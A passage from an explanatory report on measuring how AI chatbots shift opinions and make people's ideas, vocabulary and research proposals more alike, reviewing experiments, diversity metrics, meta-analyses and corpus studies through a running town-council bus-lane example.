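| Endorsement on reflection | Learning | The resident keeps the opinion after hearing about the benefit |
| Agreement with informed deliberation | Distortion | The townspeople moved the other way |

Both the resident and the townspeople can be reasonable, because the resident has an unusual stake in the bus stop. Endorsement on reflection is probably the best of the four tests for whether the chatbot wronged this resident. But if thousands of residents hear the same three points, and most have no relative who uses the clinic, the council's consultation will understate the support an informed town would give. For that problem, the quality of the reasons and the comparison with deliberation matter more.

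An experiment can measure how much of an opinion change depends on what the chatbot omitted. Researchers would randomly assign people to discuss either the lane or travel, then give a random half of each group a short list of the missing considerations. Suppose average opposition on the 0–10 scale comes out as follows.

| | No list | List of missing considerations |
|---|---|---|
| **Discussed travel** | 5.0 | 4.8 |
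| **Discussed the lane** | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The conversation raises opposition by 0.5 points without the list but by only 0.2 with it, so 0.3 of the 0.5 points depends on the omission. People in the travel group need the list too, because it lowers opposition even among those who never discussed the lane. The remaining 0.2 could come from sound arguments that people still accept after hearing the other side, or from false claims that the list did not correct, so the researchers would also need to check the chatbot's facts.

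## Measuring whether a group's ideas become more alike

A chatbot could make residents' suggestions to their town council more alike without changing the town's average opinion of the bus lane. Suppose the council asks residents how to speed up the buses, and most of those who consult a chatbot propose some version of the same traffic-light scheme. To detect this, a researcher has to compare the proposals with one another, and then with proposals from similar residents who worked without AI.

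### From proposals to a diversity score

Researchers randomly assign people to do the same task with or without AI. They reduce each contribution to its key points, turn each point into an embedding, and calculate how far apart different people's points are. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues used this method in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) to compare short essays on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. A language model extracted three to five points from each essay, taking claims from the argumentative essays and themes or story elements from the creative ones.

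If the ideas aren't extracted from the texts first, similar style can be mistaken for similar ideas. If ten residents ask a chatbot to polish ten unrelated proposals, embeddings of the full texts may move closer together just because the texts now have the same tone. Varied wording could also hide similar ideas. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that language models make wording more varied while making the underlying ideas more alike. Extraction can also introduce errors, because a model may summarise an odd proposal as a familiar one, so people should check a sample of the summaries without knowing which group each came from.

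The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Points with nearly the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated points score much lower. If people make several points each, the similarity between two people is the average over every pairing of one person's point with one of the other's. The group's diversity is the average distance, 1 − s, over all pairs of its n members:

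D = 2 ÷ [n(n − 1)] × Σ (1 − sᵢⱼ)

The sum includes each pair of people, i and j, once.

In an invented example, four residents each send the council a proposal written without AI. Four similar residents consult a chatbot first.

| Pair of residents | Similarity without AI | Similarity with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
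| 2 and 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Mean similarity** | **0.30** | **0.50** |
| **Mean distance (D)** | **0.70** | **0.50** |

Suppose council officers also rate the proposals from 0 to 10, without knowing who used the chatbot, and the average is 5 without AI and 6 with it. The typical proposal is better, but the council has less variety to choose from.

That may or may not be a good trade. A council that will adopt only one scheme cares most about the best proposal. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) explains that the quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, and how much their quality varies. Very similar proposals probably vary less in quality, so a higher average doesn't guarantee a better winner.

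A similarity score means little on its own, because different embedding models give different scores to the same texts, and answers to a narrow question resemble each other more than answers to a broad one. Researchers should compare scores only if they come from the same embedding model and from groups that had the same task.

### Why researchers should resample people

A group of 100 residents forms 4,950 pairs, but each person appears in 99 of them. Treating the pairs as independent observations makes a result look more certain than it is, as in the comparison of Indian and American essays by Agarwal and colleagues.

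Suppose the 4,950 similarities have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the similarities of two pairs that share a person have a correlation of 0.1. Treating all the similarities as independent would give a standard error of 0.0021 for their average. The correct figure is about 0.0097, more than four times as large.

A researcher can draw 100 people at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average similarity. After 1,000 such draws, the spread of the averages shows how uncertain the original average is. If a draw includes the same person twice, the researcher should leave out the comparison of that person with themselves, because its similarity of 1 would make the group look too uniform.

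Kumar and colleagues resampled whole essays in this way, drawing 15 at a time for each essay question in each group. To test whether two groups differed, they pooled the essays, shuffled the group labels 1,000 times, and checked how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones.

### What an average distance can miss

The mean distance between proposals can be almost the same for two groups with very different numbers of ideas. Suppose 50 of 100 residents propose one scheme to the council, and the other 50 propose another that has nothing in common with it, which is a distance of 1. The mean distance is about 0.51. If all 100 propose different schemes, each at a distance of 0.5 from every other, the mean distance is 0.50, although the council has 100 ideas instead of two.

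Counting unique ideas would distinguish these cases. Someone has to decide when two proposals count as the same idea, and the groups must be the same size, because an idea is less likely to be unique in a larger group.

Researchers could also measure how much of the human idea space a group covers. They could sort proposals from many unaided residents into clusters, then count how many clusters the AI users reach. If they reach 12 of 20, their coverage is 60%. Coverage grows with the number of ideas. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of AI-generated product ideas from 100 to 1,000, coverage came close to the human level, though the AI ideas still rarely reached some areas that people had explored. Coverage also excludes ideas that no unaided person had, so researchers should report those separately.

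A narrower range of ideas would matter less if AI removed only bad ones. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this by scoring how far each human response was from the clusters of ideas that AI produced for the same task. Responses further from the AI's ideas did better on five of nine outcomes, including the rated creativity of college admissions essays, and about equally well on the other four.

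They also compared unusual uses for a fork suggested by 193 unaided people with those from 100 people who worked with GPT-4. The unaided responses extended further beyond the common clusters. The two groups were separate samples, so differences between the people could explain some of the gap.

### Better ideas that are more alike

An early experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, either once or up to five times. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by people offered up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those written alone. The usefulness score included how publishable a story seemed.

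Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group. On a 0-to-100 scale, similarity was 0.87 points higher for people offered one idea and 0.72 points higher for those offered five. They describe these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among stories written alone. But that range was only 8.1 points wide and depended on the two most extreme stories, so the percentages can make the effect sound larger than it is.

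AI users' stories were also about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas than unaided stories were to AI ideas on the same topic. This suggests that the stories became more alike because writers started from similar ideas. But Doshi and Hauser compared whole stories rather than their key points, so phrases that writers took from the AI could also have contributed to the similarity.

The contrast was much sharper in one of the brainstorming experiments that Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025). People had to invent a toy using a fan and a brick. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, only 6% of ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100% for people without it. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that nine people who used ChatGPT independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze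 Castle".

The ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. The comparisons reuse data from one series of experiments, so they aren't independent. Meincke attributes the lower diversity to the model, which tends towards the same likely answers when given the same prompt many times. Participants also wrote similar prompts, so part of the convergence may have come from how they used ChatGPT.

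### Why two meta-analyses disagree

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effects from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant homogenization effect. A conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports the size of the effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores are roughly bell-shaped, about 63% of AI-assisted work would be more similar to other people's work than the average unassisted piece is. The effect was stronger in tasks that limited what ideas could be about than in very open ones. The council's question about buses limits ideas in this way.

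Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found a much larger effect, a fall in diversity of 0.86 standard deviations. That average rests on only six observations from four studies, and the results varied widely. About 94% of that variation reflected differences between the studies rather than chance. Even if 0.86 is the right average, the variation they estimate implies that the true effect could range from a fall of about two standard deviations in one setting to a slight increase in another.

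One observation also had an unusually large influence on the average effect, which falls to 0.66 without it. One of the four studies appears to have compared stories by people with stories by 60 language models. That would measure how alike the models' own stories are, rather than how AI affects people who use it.

The unit of measurement can also greatly change the reported effect size. In the four-resident example, AI raises average similarity by 0.20. That is 2.2 standard deviations if the researcher uses the spread among pairs, but 5.2 if the researcher first averages each resident's three similarities and uses the spread among residents. Meta-analyses combine studies that measured diversity in different ways, which may explain some of the disagreement between them.

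The estimate by de Rooij and Biskjaer is the better guide because it draws on far more evidence. But it averages over many tasks and tools, and includes work that contains AI-written text.

### Copied text and borrowed ideas

Nine people in the toy experiment almost certainly took the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle" from ChatGPT, so the experiment partly measured how often ChatGPT repeats itself. A study of how AI influences thinking when none of its text remains has to exclude such copying.

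Some experiments come closer by showing people AI ideas and asking them to write their own. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries. They read creative uses for an everyday object, such as a tyre, and then submitted one of their own. The examples they read came from earlier participants, with no, few or many ChatGPT ideas mixed in, depending on the condition. Each new answer became an example for later participants in the same condition.

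When participants saw many AI examples, their ideas became more diverse, and diversity grew faster as the experiment went on. Individual ideas were no more creative. The comparison group saw ideas from other people, which can also make a group's ideas more alike, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the other studies. Diversity may have increased because the AI's ideas introduced material that this chain of participants would not have produced. The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing other people's examples with AI examples, and doesn't show that AI examples make people's ideas more diverse than thinking alone would.

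*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) did include people who worked without AI. In the first part of an experiment with 460 people, some saw seven AI-generated uses for an object and could use them in their answers. As a group, their ideas were about as diverse as those of people who saw none. Many seem to have preferred their own ideas, since they submitted nearly two fewer per round than the seven on the list.

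| Experiment | What people got from the AI | Group's ideas, against the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* | Answers they could submit | Less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons |
| Doshi and Hauser | Three-sentence story ideas | Slightly more alike |
| Kumar and colleagues (2026), one assistant | Feedback and suggestions while writing | Slightly more alike |
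| Kumar and colleagues (2024), list of ideas | Seven ideas they could use | No clear difference |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues, many AI ideas | Examples mixed with other people's | More diverse |

The narrowing looks largest in experiments where people could submit the AI's answer unchanged. But the experiments also differ in their tasks, models and measures, so the table can't show that copying caused the difference. A direct test would compare the ideas-only group in the four-group design with the group that may also keep the AI's wording.

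### Assistants that ask questions

If people converge because they receive similar ideas, an assistant might avoid this by helping them while supplying few ideas of its own. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people for new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. One assistant rewrote the idea a person typed in. Another offered analogies and facts to prompt alternatives, then asked questions to help the person develop one. One participant who had suggested using car cameras for video calls learned from this second assistant that the cameras can work in low light, and developed the idea into a personal security system.

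Ideas developed with the questioning assistant were 0.76 standard deviations more diverse than those the other assistant rewrote. Experts also rated them 0.36 standard deviations higher in quality than ideas from people without AI. People found the questioning assistant much more demanding to use.

The gap in diversity has at least two possible causes. The rewriting assistant may have made people's ideas more alike, or it may have made only their wording more alike. Maier and colleagues compared embeddings of the full descriptions, so the gap could reflect either. In a sample of 20 conversations with the rewriting assistant, 90% of people accepted its version. Diversity was no higher with the questioning assistant than with an ordinary chatbot from which people could copy and paste, so people don't always need a special assistant to keep their ideas varied.

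Maier and colleagues also measured how far each person's first and final ideas lay from the average of everyone's first ideas. Between the first idea and the final one, that distance fell by 0.09 with the rewriting assistant and rose by 0.07 with the questioning one. A rise shows that people moved away from where the group began, but they could all have moved in the same direction. If every resident began with a different complaint about buses and ended with the same plan for a tram, all of them could be further from the starting average. Comparing the final ideas with one another therefore gives better evidence of whether they became more alike.

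### Using more than one model

In the 2026 essay experiment by Kumar and colleagues, some people wrote with one assistant, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. Others used both, and each model had a different role. For an argumentative essay, one model focused on counterarguments and the other on logic and evidence.

| Group | Average similarity of key points |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.735 |
| One model | 0.748 |
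| Two models | 0.737 |

Similarity differed significantly between one model and no AI (p = 0.033), and with two models it was almost exactly the same as without AI. But the direct comparison between one and two models was not significant (p = 0.065), so these results don't establish that using two models reduces similarity compared with using one. If it does, the cause could be the separate roles rather than the second model. Giving the two roles to two copies of the same model would test this.

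Of the 419 people recruited, only 247 passed an attention check and wrote at least 40 words in both essays. An assistant can help someone reach 40 words, so the minimum may have kept different kinds of people in each group. Kumar and colleagues suspect that automated respondents account for many of the exclusions. If some of these respondents remained in the group without AI, AI probably wrote some of that group's essays too, which would hide some of the homogenization.

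Using a mix of models can only diversify a group's ideas as far as the models differ. Terwiesch and colleagues found that combining product ideas from several companies' models increased diversity, as did giving a model varied personas or constraints. Yet when Moon and colleagues pooled uses for a brick from 66 models, the responses of unaided people still extended well beyond the models' range.

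The variety could also come from a single model. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment by giving writers deliberately varied story ideas. It proposes that people converge because they receive similar ideas, not because of a fixed limitation of AI. A chatbot company could therefore reduce the effect by varying its suggestions across users, although no individual user would notice a difference.

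### Ideas after the AI has gone

The clearest evidence of influence without surviving text comes from tasks that people do after losing access to AI. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 460 people first thought of uses for three objects. One group saw lists of AI ideas, and another saw AI-written strategies based on SCAMPER, an established brainstorming technique. A third group had no help. After playing the game Snake for a minute, all three groups thought of uses for a new object without AI.

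People who had seen strategies produced more similar ideas as a group, even though they had no AI text to copy. Those who had seen lists of ideas showed no clear effect. A general strategy can carry over from a shoe to a bottle more easily than a particular use for a shoe can.

This group effect is less certain than it sounds. Kumar and colleagues estimated each group's diversity from 150 random draws of seven ideas and appear, from their description, to have tested for differences across those draws. The draws reuse the same people's ideas, so they don't add evidence the way new participants would. A separate result avoids this problem. People who had seen strategies also produced more similar ideas within their own lists than people who had worked alone (p = 0.017). But this doesn't show that the group's ideas became more alike, because a person's list can become narrower without becoming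 more like anyone else's.

It is also unclear how much the AI mattered. A printed guide to the same brainstorming technique might have had the same effect, and no group in the experiment received one.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 61 students to do creative tasks for five days, either with ChatGPT or alone. Both groups also worked without AI the day before this period, the day after it, and about a month later. Before anyone used ChatGPT, average similarity was 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the other. On day 30, when the students thought of uses for a sponge, it was 0.39 among former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the rest.

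Students who used ChatGPT produced more novel and useful ideas while they had access, but this advantage disappeared when they worked alone on day 7. Liu and colleagues report no advantage on day 30 either, although one of their tables shows a significant difference in novelty. If the results hold, some of the added similarity among the students' ideas lasted longer than the gain in creativity.

These findings may not hold, because 61 students is a small sample. The two groups contain 465 and 435 pairs of students, so a test that counts each pair separately would greatly overstate the certainty of the difference on day 30. Students in the ChatGPT group may also have kept using it in their own time during the month, so the similarity could reflect recent use. De Rooij and Biskjaer conclude only that homogenization may persist after people stop using AI, and this evidence supports little more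 than that.

### Narrower ideas or less effort

People can also do worse after using AI for reasons unrelated to the range of their ideas. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then removed it without warning. In their second experiment, which corrected a problem with how the first had excluded participants, the AI group solved 71% of the remaining problems and the other group solved 77%. Every problem had one correct answer, so the gap reflects weaker skill or less effort rather than a loss of idea diversity.

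Creative tasks can mix these effects. In an experiment with 96 people, *When AI Joins the Brainstorm* (La Scala, Berney and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing an AI participant's ideas made people produce fewer and less original ideas. Producing fewer ideas doesn't show that different people's ideas became more alike. In Kumar and colleagues' unaided round, people who had seen AI strategies were less original but produced about as many ideas as the others, so giving up sooner probably doesn't explain the result.

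A group can look homogenized because its members put in less effort. If most people think of the obvious ideas first, a group that stops early will submit mainly obvious ideas. Suppose unaided residents usually begin with "run more buses" and think of more unusual proposals later. Residents used to a chatbot might stop after the first idea, and their proposals would be more alike even if none came from the chatbot.

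Researchers can distinguish people who retained the AI's ideas from people who stopped thinking sooner by comparing the same number of ideas from each person and checking what those ideas converge on. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured adoption by finding the AI example most similar to each person's idea, reasoning that people are usually inspired by a single example. The same calculation would work for later unaided tasks if researchers kept the AI's earlier suggestions and also scored people who had never seen them. If former chatbot users now favour traffic-light schemes, which the chatbot suggested but few other residents mention, they have probably retained its ideas. If they mostly ask for more buses, which other residents also suggest first, they may have stopped thinking sooner.

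## Looking for the influence in published writing and speech

If chatbots are changing how people think outside the laboratory, the change should leave traces in what millions of people publish and say. Because nobody assigned those people to use or avoid AI, researchers treat the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a natural experiment, an event that changed many people's exposure to AI at a known time.

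Suppose a town council has kept every letter from residents since 2012. A researcher first lists words or arguments that chatbots produce much more often than people do, then counts them in the letters from before 2022 to see whether they were already becoming more common. A rise that begins soon after ChatGPT's release is stronger evidence of AI influence if it is larger among residents who are likely to use chatbots, and if comparable words that chatbots don't overuse don't become more common too. The researcher also has to rule out other causes, such as a new bus scheme that changed what residents wrote about.

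### Words that models overuse

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, took this approach to news. Juzek drew up to 100,000 sentences per language from news published in 2020 and 2021, gave the first half of each sentence to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and compared the model's ending with the journalist's. The score for each word is

log (share of AI endings containing the word ÷ share of human endings containing it)

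"Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's 100,000 English endings and in only 16 of the journalists'.

Juzek then tracked the 20 most overused nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, with an average rise of 15.1% across all 34. Words that the model and the journalists had used about equally often became 4.5% less common. The changes in the overused words ranged from a rise of 88.9% in Romanian to a fall of 33.2% in Persian. In English, they became 25.5% more common.

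The comparison words make it unlikely that something affecting vocabulary in general caused the rise. For ten languages, Juzek also followed words for emphasis, importance and care back to 2012. Their use was fairly stable, then rose considerably after 2022, so a steady long-term trend can't explain most of the increase. The earlier data matter because the baseline years, 2020 and 2021, were during the pandemic. Other words on the English list, such as "captivated" and "conservationist", may have been unusually rare while Covid dominated the news.

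Juzek could not rule out a change in the mix of news sites, because the archive contains shuffled sentences with no record of their sources. Statistical significance doesn't help, because almost any change is significant in a sample of 298 million lines. The shift was significant in all 34 languages, including the eight where the words became less common.

### Pasted text or changed habits

Even if ChatGPT certainly caused a rise in the use of some words, journalists may have published sentences that AI wrote, or they may have picked up its vocabulary and used it in their own sentences. Only the second would be influence with no AI-written text remaining.

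A small amount of pasted AI text can make a word much more common. In Juzek's test, the model used "emphasize" about 324 times as often as journalists did. If AI-written news used it at that rate, replacing one human sentence in 1,000 with an AI sentence would make the word about 32% more common in news. Real AI articles probably use it less than that, but the increases in news could still have happened without any journalist changing their vocabulary.

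In some kinds of writing, AI text is now so common that word counts are weak evidence of people's own habits. 李 (2026), in *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界*, describes a study in which economists ran the abstracts of more than 226,000 US doctoral dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Pangram flagged AI text in 1.7% of abstracts from 2023, 18.8% from 2025 and 29.4% from the first five months of 2026. It labelled 90% of the flagged abstracts entirely AI-generated.

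Writing can also become more uniform without AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, and measures the share of four-word phrases that occur in at least two papers. The share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020 and stayed between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025. The rise began three conferences before any authors could have used tools like ChatGPT, and the share returned to 0.39% in 2026, when AI use was probably at its highest. Comparing only 2020 with 2025 would miss this and make ChatGPT look responsible. The most widely shared phrases in the 2020 sample came from the publisher's permission notice, which had appeared in only 6% of papers the year before.

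The types of words that become more common can help explain why usage changed. During the pandemic, the words that suddenly spread in medical abstracts were mainly nouns such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", because researchers had a new subject. After ChatGPT's release, they were mainly verbs such as "delves" and "showcasing", according to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*. These verbs suit almost any subject, so a change in research topics probably doesn't explain their rise.

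Another method is to compare groups of writers. *Bridging Language Barriers* (2025) analyses more than a million research abstracts, using the origins of authors' names to guess who is a native English speaker. After ChatGPT's release, the two groups' abstracts became more similar in how varied their vocabulary was. This suggests AI's influence, because a general change in academic English should have affected both groups similarly, and non-native speakers have more reason to use AI. But chatbots could have caused all of this by rewriting abstracts, without changing how any author writes unaided.

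Filtering with a text detector can't fully separate pasted AI text from changed habits. A researcher could discard everything the detector flags, then check whether AI-favoured words still become more common in the rest. But detectors rely partly on word choice, so people who have picked up enough of a model's vocabulary are more likely to be flagged, and the filter could remove some of the people the researcher is looking for. It would also keep any AI text that the detector missed.

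It is safer to study people when they have to find their own words. Liu and colleagues did this by testing students a month after taking ChatGPT away, but they had only 61 participants. For a whole population, the best available source is recorded conversation.

### Unscripted speech

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022, totaling about 22 million words, and looked for 34 words whose use in writing had risen sharply since ChatGPT's release. Only 20 of those words occurred in the recordings. Fourteen became more common, five significantly, and six became less common, two significantly ("crucial" and "realm"). On a weighted average, use of the 20 words rose by about 23%, compared with a non-significant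 3% for their synonyms.

The evidence for individual words is thin. "Delve" rose by 47%, but only from roughly 32 uses to 50, too few to be significant. "Align" did rise significantly, perhaps because technology podcasts now talk more about aligning AI with human goals. The mix of speakers also changed. Each podcast supplied as many episodes after 2022 as before, but Lex Fridman's episodes became longer, and his show's share of all the words grew from about a fifth to almost a third.

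A much larger study addresses several of these problems. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) first examined 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and found that words ChatGPT favours had become more common. But academics often read from scripts, which AI may have helped write. For an updated version, the researchers collected podcasts published up to April 2026 and used software to keep only the 824,634 episodes that sounded like spontaneous conversation. They used the same transcription software for every episode because YouTube's captions showed a sudden increase in "um" around May 2020, probably from a change in the captioning system.

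Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They weighted other words so that their combined use closely followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release, and assumed that this would have continued without ChatGPT. They left out close synonyms because ChatGPT may have affected those too. If speakers replaced "explore" with "delve", comparing the two would exaggerate the rise in "delve".

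| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13–18 months after release, against the synthetic control | Use in the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise in the use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts is well supported (95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%). The rise in education podcasts was not quite significant. In sports podcasts, whose speakers may have had less contact with AI text, use of the word was 7% below the control.

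"Delve" is not the only word ChatGPT favours that has become more common in speech. Yakura and colleagues scored 3,535 words by how strongly ChatGPT favours them and examined the top 1%. Of those 36 words, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release, 13 of them clearly, and only two clearly became less common. The researchers repeated the test with 28 earlier dates as pretend release dates and found no comparable change. However, words that ChatGPT uses less often than people do have not become rarer in speech, which would be surprising if people were adopting its whole style.

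The fall in "delve" after mid-2024 shows how a word count can mislead. By then, many people had learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI, and newer versions of ChatGPT used it less. If speakers avoid a word so they won't sound like a chatbot, AI has still influenced them, but a researcher who looked only at the latest data would see no adoption. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed above their expected levels.

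Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether a chatbot can change how people speak. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with an AI that used one of two synonyms for each thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no AI present. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 noticed anything odd about the AI's vocabulary. People pick up words from one another to a similar extent. The difference with AI is that hundreds of millions of people are talking to the same few models.

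The podcasts and the experiment are good evidence that people pick up vocabulary from AI and use it when none of the AI's text is in front of them. Some podcast speakers may have learned the words indirectly, from AI-written articles or from colleagues, but that is still influence. A larger limitation is that a change in vocabulary doesn't show a change in thought. Someone can start saying "meticulous" instead of "careful" and hold the same opinions as before. To look for changes in framing, researchers could apply the same methods to arguments, for example by counting how many speakers at recorded council meetings raise parking first when they discuss a bus lane.

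### From words to ideas

Moon and colleagues compared college admissions essays by 372,793 applicants before and after ChatGPT's release. The vocabulary became more varied while the ideas became more alike, both within essays and between them. A researcher who measured only vocabulary would have concluded that the essays were becoming more diverse. Some of the change may have had other causes. For example, the US Supreme Court restricted the use of race in admissions in June 2023, which could have affected what applicants wrote about.

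In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied applications for US federal research funding. They examined about 5,700 confidential proposals from two universities, including rejected ones, and about 131,000 published summaries of grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

They inferred AI use from vocabulary. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite summaries from 2021, then measured how often each word occurs in the human and AI versions. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI ones. If it appears in 2% of sentences in a newer set of proposals, AI wrote or altered about a quarter of them, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The actual method combines such evidence across many words.

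Qian and colleagues used embeddings to measure each summary's average distance from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year, then ranked the summary against others from its own year. Summaries with high AI involvement (the 75th percentile) ranked about five percentile points lower in distinctiveness than those with low involvement (the 25th percentile) for NSF grants, and about four points lower for NIH grants. The confidential proposals showed the same pattern, so it doesn't come only from which projects the agencies chose. At NIH, proposals with high AI involvement were also about four percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement, which would give applicants a reason to keep using AI.

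The fall in distinctiveness probably reflects what the projects were about or how scientists presented them, rather than more conventional wording. Qian and colleagues measured the 2021 summaries before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote them. The science was the same in both versions, and the average distance hardly changed.

It is harder to tell whether AI caused the fall, because AI users differ from other people. Cong and Zhu (2025), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, found large differences in AI use by discipline, gender, native language and career stage across 627,000 papers. In the dissertation study that 李 describes, among graduates with first degrees from the US, those with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely to take academic jobs. Daniel Gross, one of the economists, suggested that students who plan to leave academia may be more willing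 to use AI because they don't expect anyone to judge them on the thesis. Such students may also choose more conventional topics, whether or not they use AI.

Qian and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing each scientist's proposals with others by the same scientist. This controls for lasting differences between scientists, but not for differences between one scientist's projects. For example, a scientist may use AI for a routine proposal and write a more daring one without it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as correlations. Repeating the analysis on proposals from before ChatGPT would be a simple check. If the earlier proposals with more AI-like vocabulary were also less distinctive, the method may partly be detecting conventional projects.

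The grant study also can't isolate AI influence that leaves no text behind. A scientist who got the central idea from a chatbot but wrote every sentence alone would count as a non-user. If many scientists did this, and AI made their projects more conventional too, the gap between users and non-users would understate AI's effect.

刘 (2026), in *AI与人*, reports on an analysis of more than 400,000 scientific articles. It found that authors have published more since ChatGPT's release and that their articles have become more similar in content and style. *More of the same?* (2026) describes a search of more than 26,000 full papers from 2015 to 2025 for passages resembling recent work. A growing share of papers contained such passages, and the papers they cited explained almost none of the growth.

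*More of the same?* points out that similarity can rise just because there are more papers to resemble. Suppose each earlier paper has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a close match for a given passage. The chance of finding at least one match is about 63% among 1,000 earlier papers and 86% among 2,000, even if scientists are as original as ever. Comparing each year's papers with the same number of earlier ones would remove this effect. Researchers would still have to separate AI's influence from other pressures to publish safe, familiar work.

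### A narrower supply of claims

Another approach is to measure what chatbots offer people in the first place. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, put 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, to 27 language models. They used software to split the answers into about 70 million claims and group those with the same meaning. They then calculated the effective number of different claims,

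D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims that fall in group *i*. If 100 letters about a bus lane open with four points equally often, D is 4. If 70 open with parking and 10 with each of the others, D is about 2.6, because the three rarer points add less variety.

GPT-5 had the most diverse answers of the models, with an average score of 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110. Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, and GPT-5 about 16% less diverse than search. The press release, University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses the comparison and describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied. The true gap is probably larger than either figure, because the sample of web pages covered less of what search can return than the samples of answers covered of what the models can produce.

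The gap may also be closing. Newer models generally gave more varied answers than older ones, and answers were more varied when models could draw on search results. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

These figures describe the claims available to people, but nobody in the study read them. Few people open 40 web pages on a topic or ask a chatbot about it 200 times. If searchers all click the same first result, they may read the same claims, while chatbot users who word their questions differently get different answers. People also know things already, ask follow-up questions and reject some of what they read.

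More variety isn't always better, because false claims add to it. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) avoid this problem in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* by counting only valid answers and explanations. They found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones, so the models' lack of variety isn't only due to leaving out errors.

If chatbots replace search for many people, the range of claims they can easily find will probably shrink. An experiment could test whether their beliefs become more alike as a result. Researchers could randomly assign people to look into a set of unfamiliar topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and ask them a month later to write down, unaided, what they know and which of it they believe. The same formula would give the effective number of beliefs in each group.

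## Detecting AI ideas in text that people wrote themselves

A council officer who receives the resident's letter about the bus lane has no control group, keystroke log or earlier survey answer to compare it with. The resident wrote every sentence, so any sign of the chatbot's influence has to be in the letter's ideas. IdeaLens, the detector that Rajendhran and colleagues released in October 2026, looks for signs of AI influence in a text's ideas, regardless of who wrote the sentences.

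### Replacing a document with an outline

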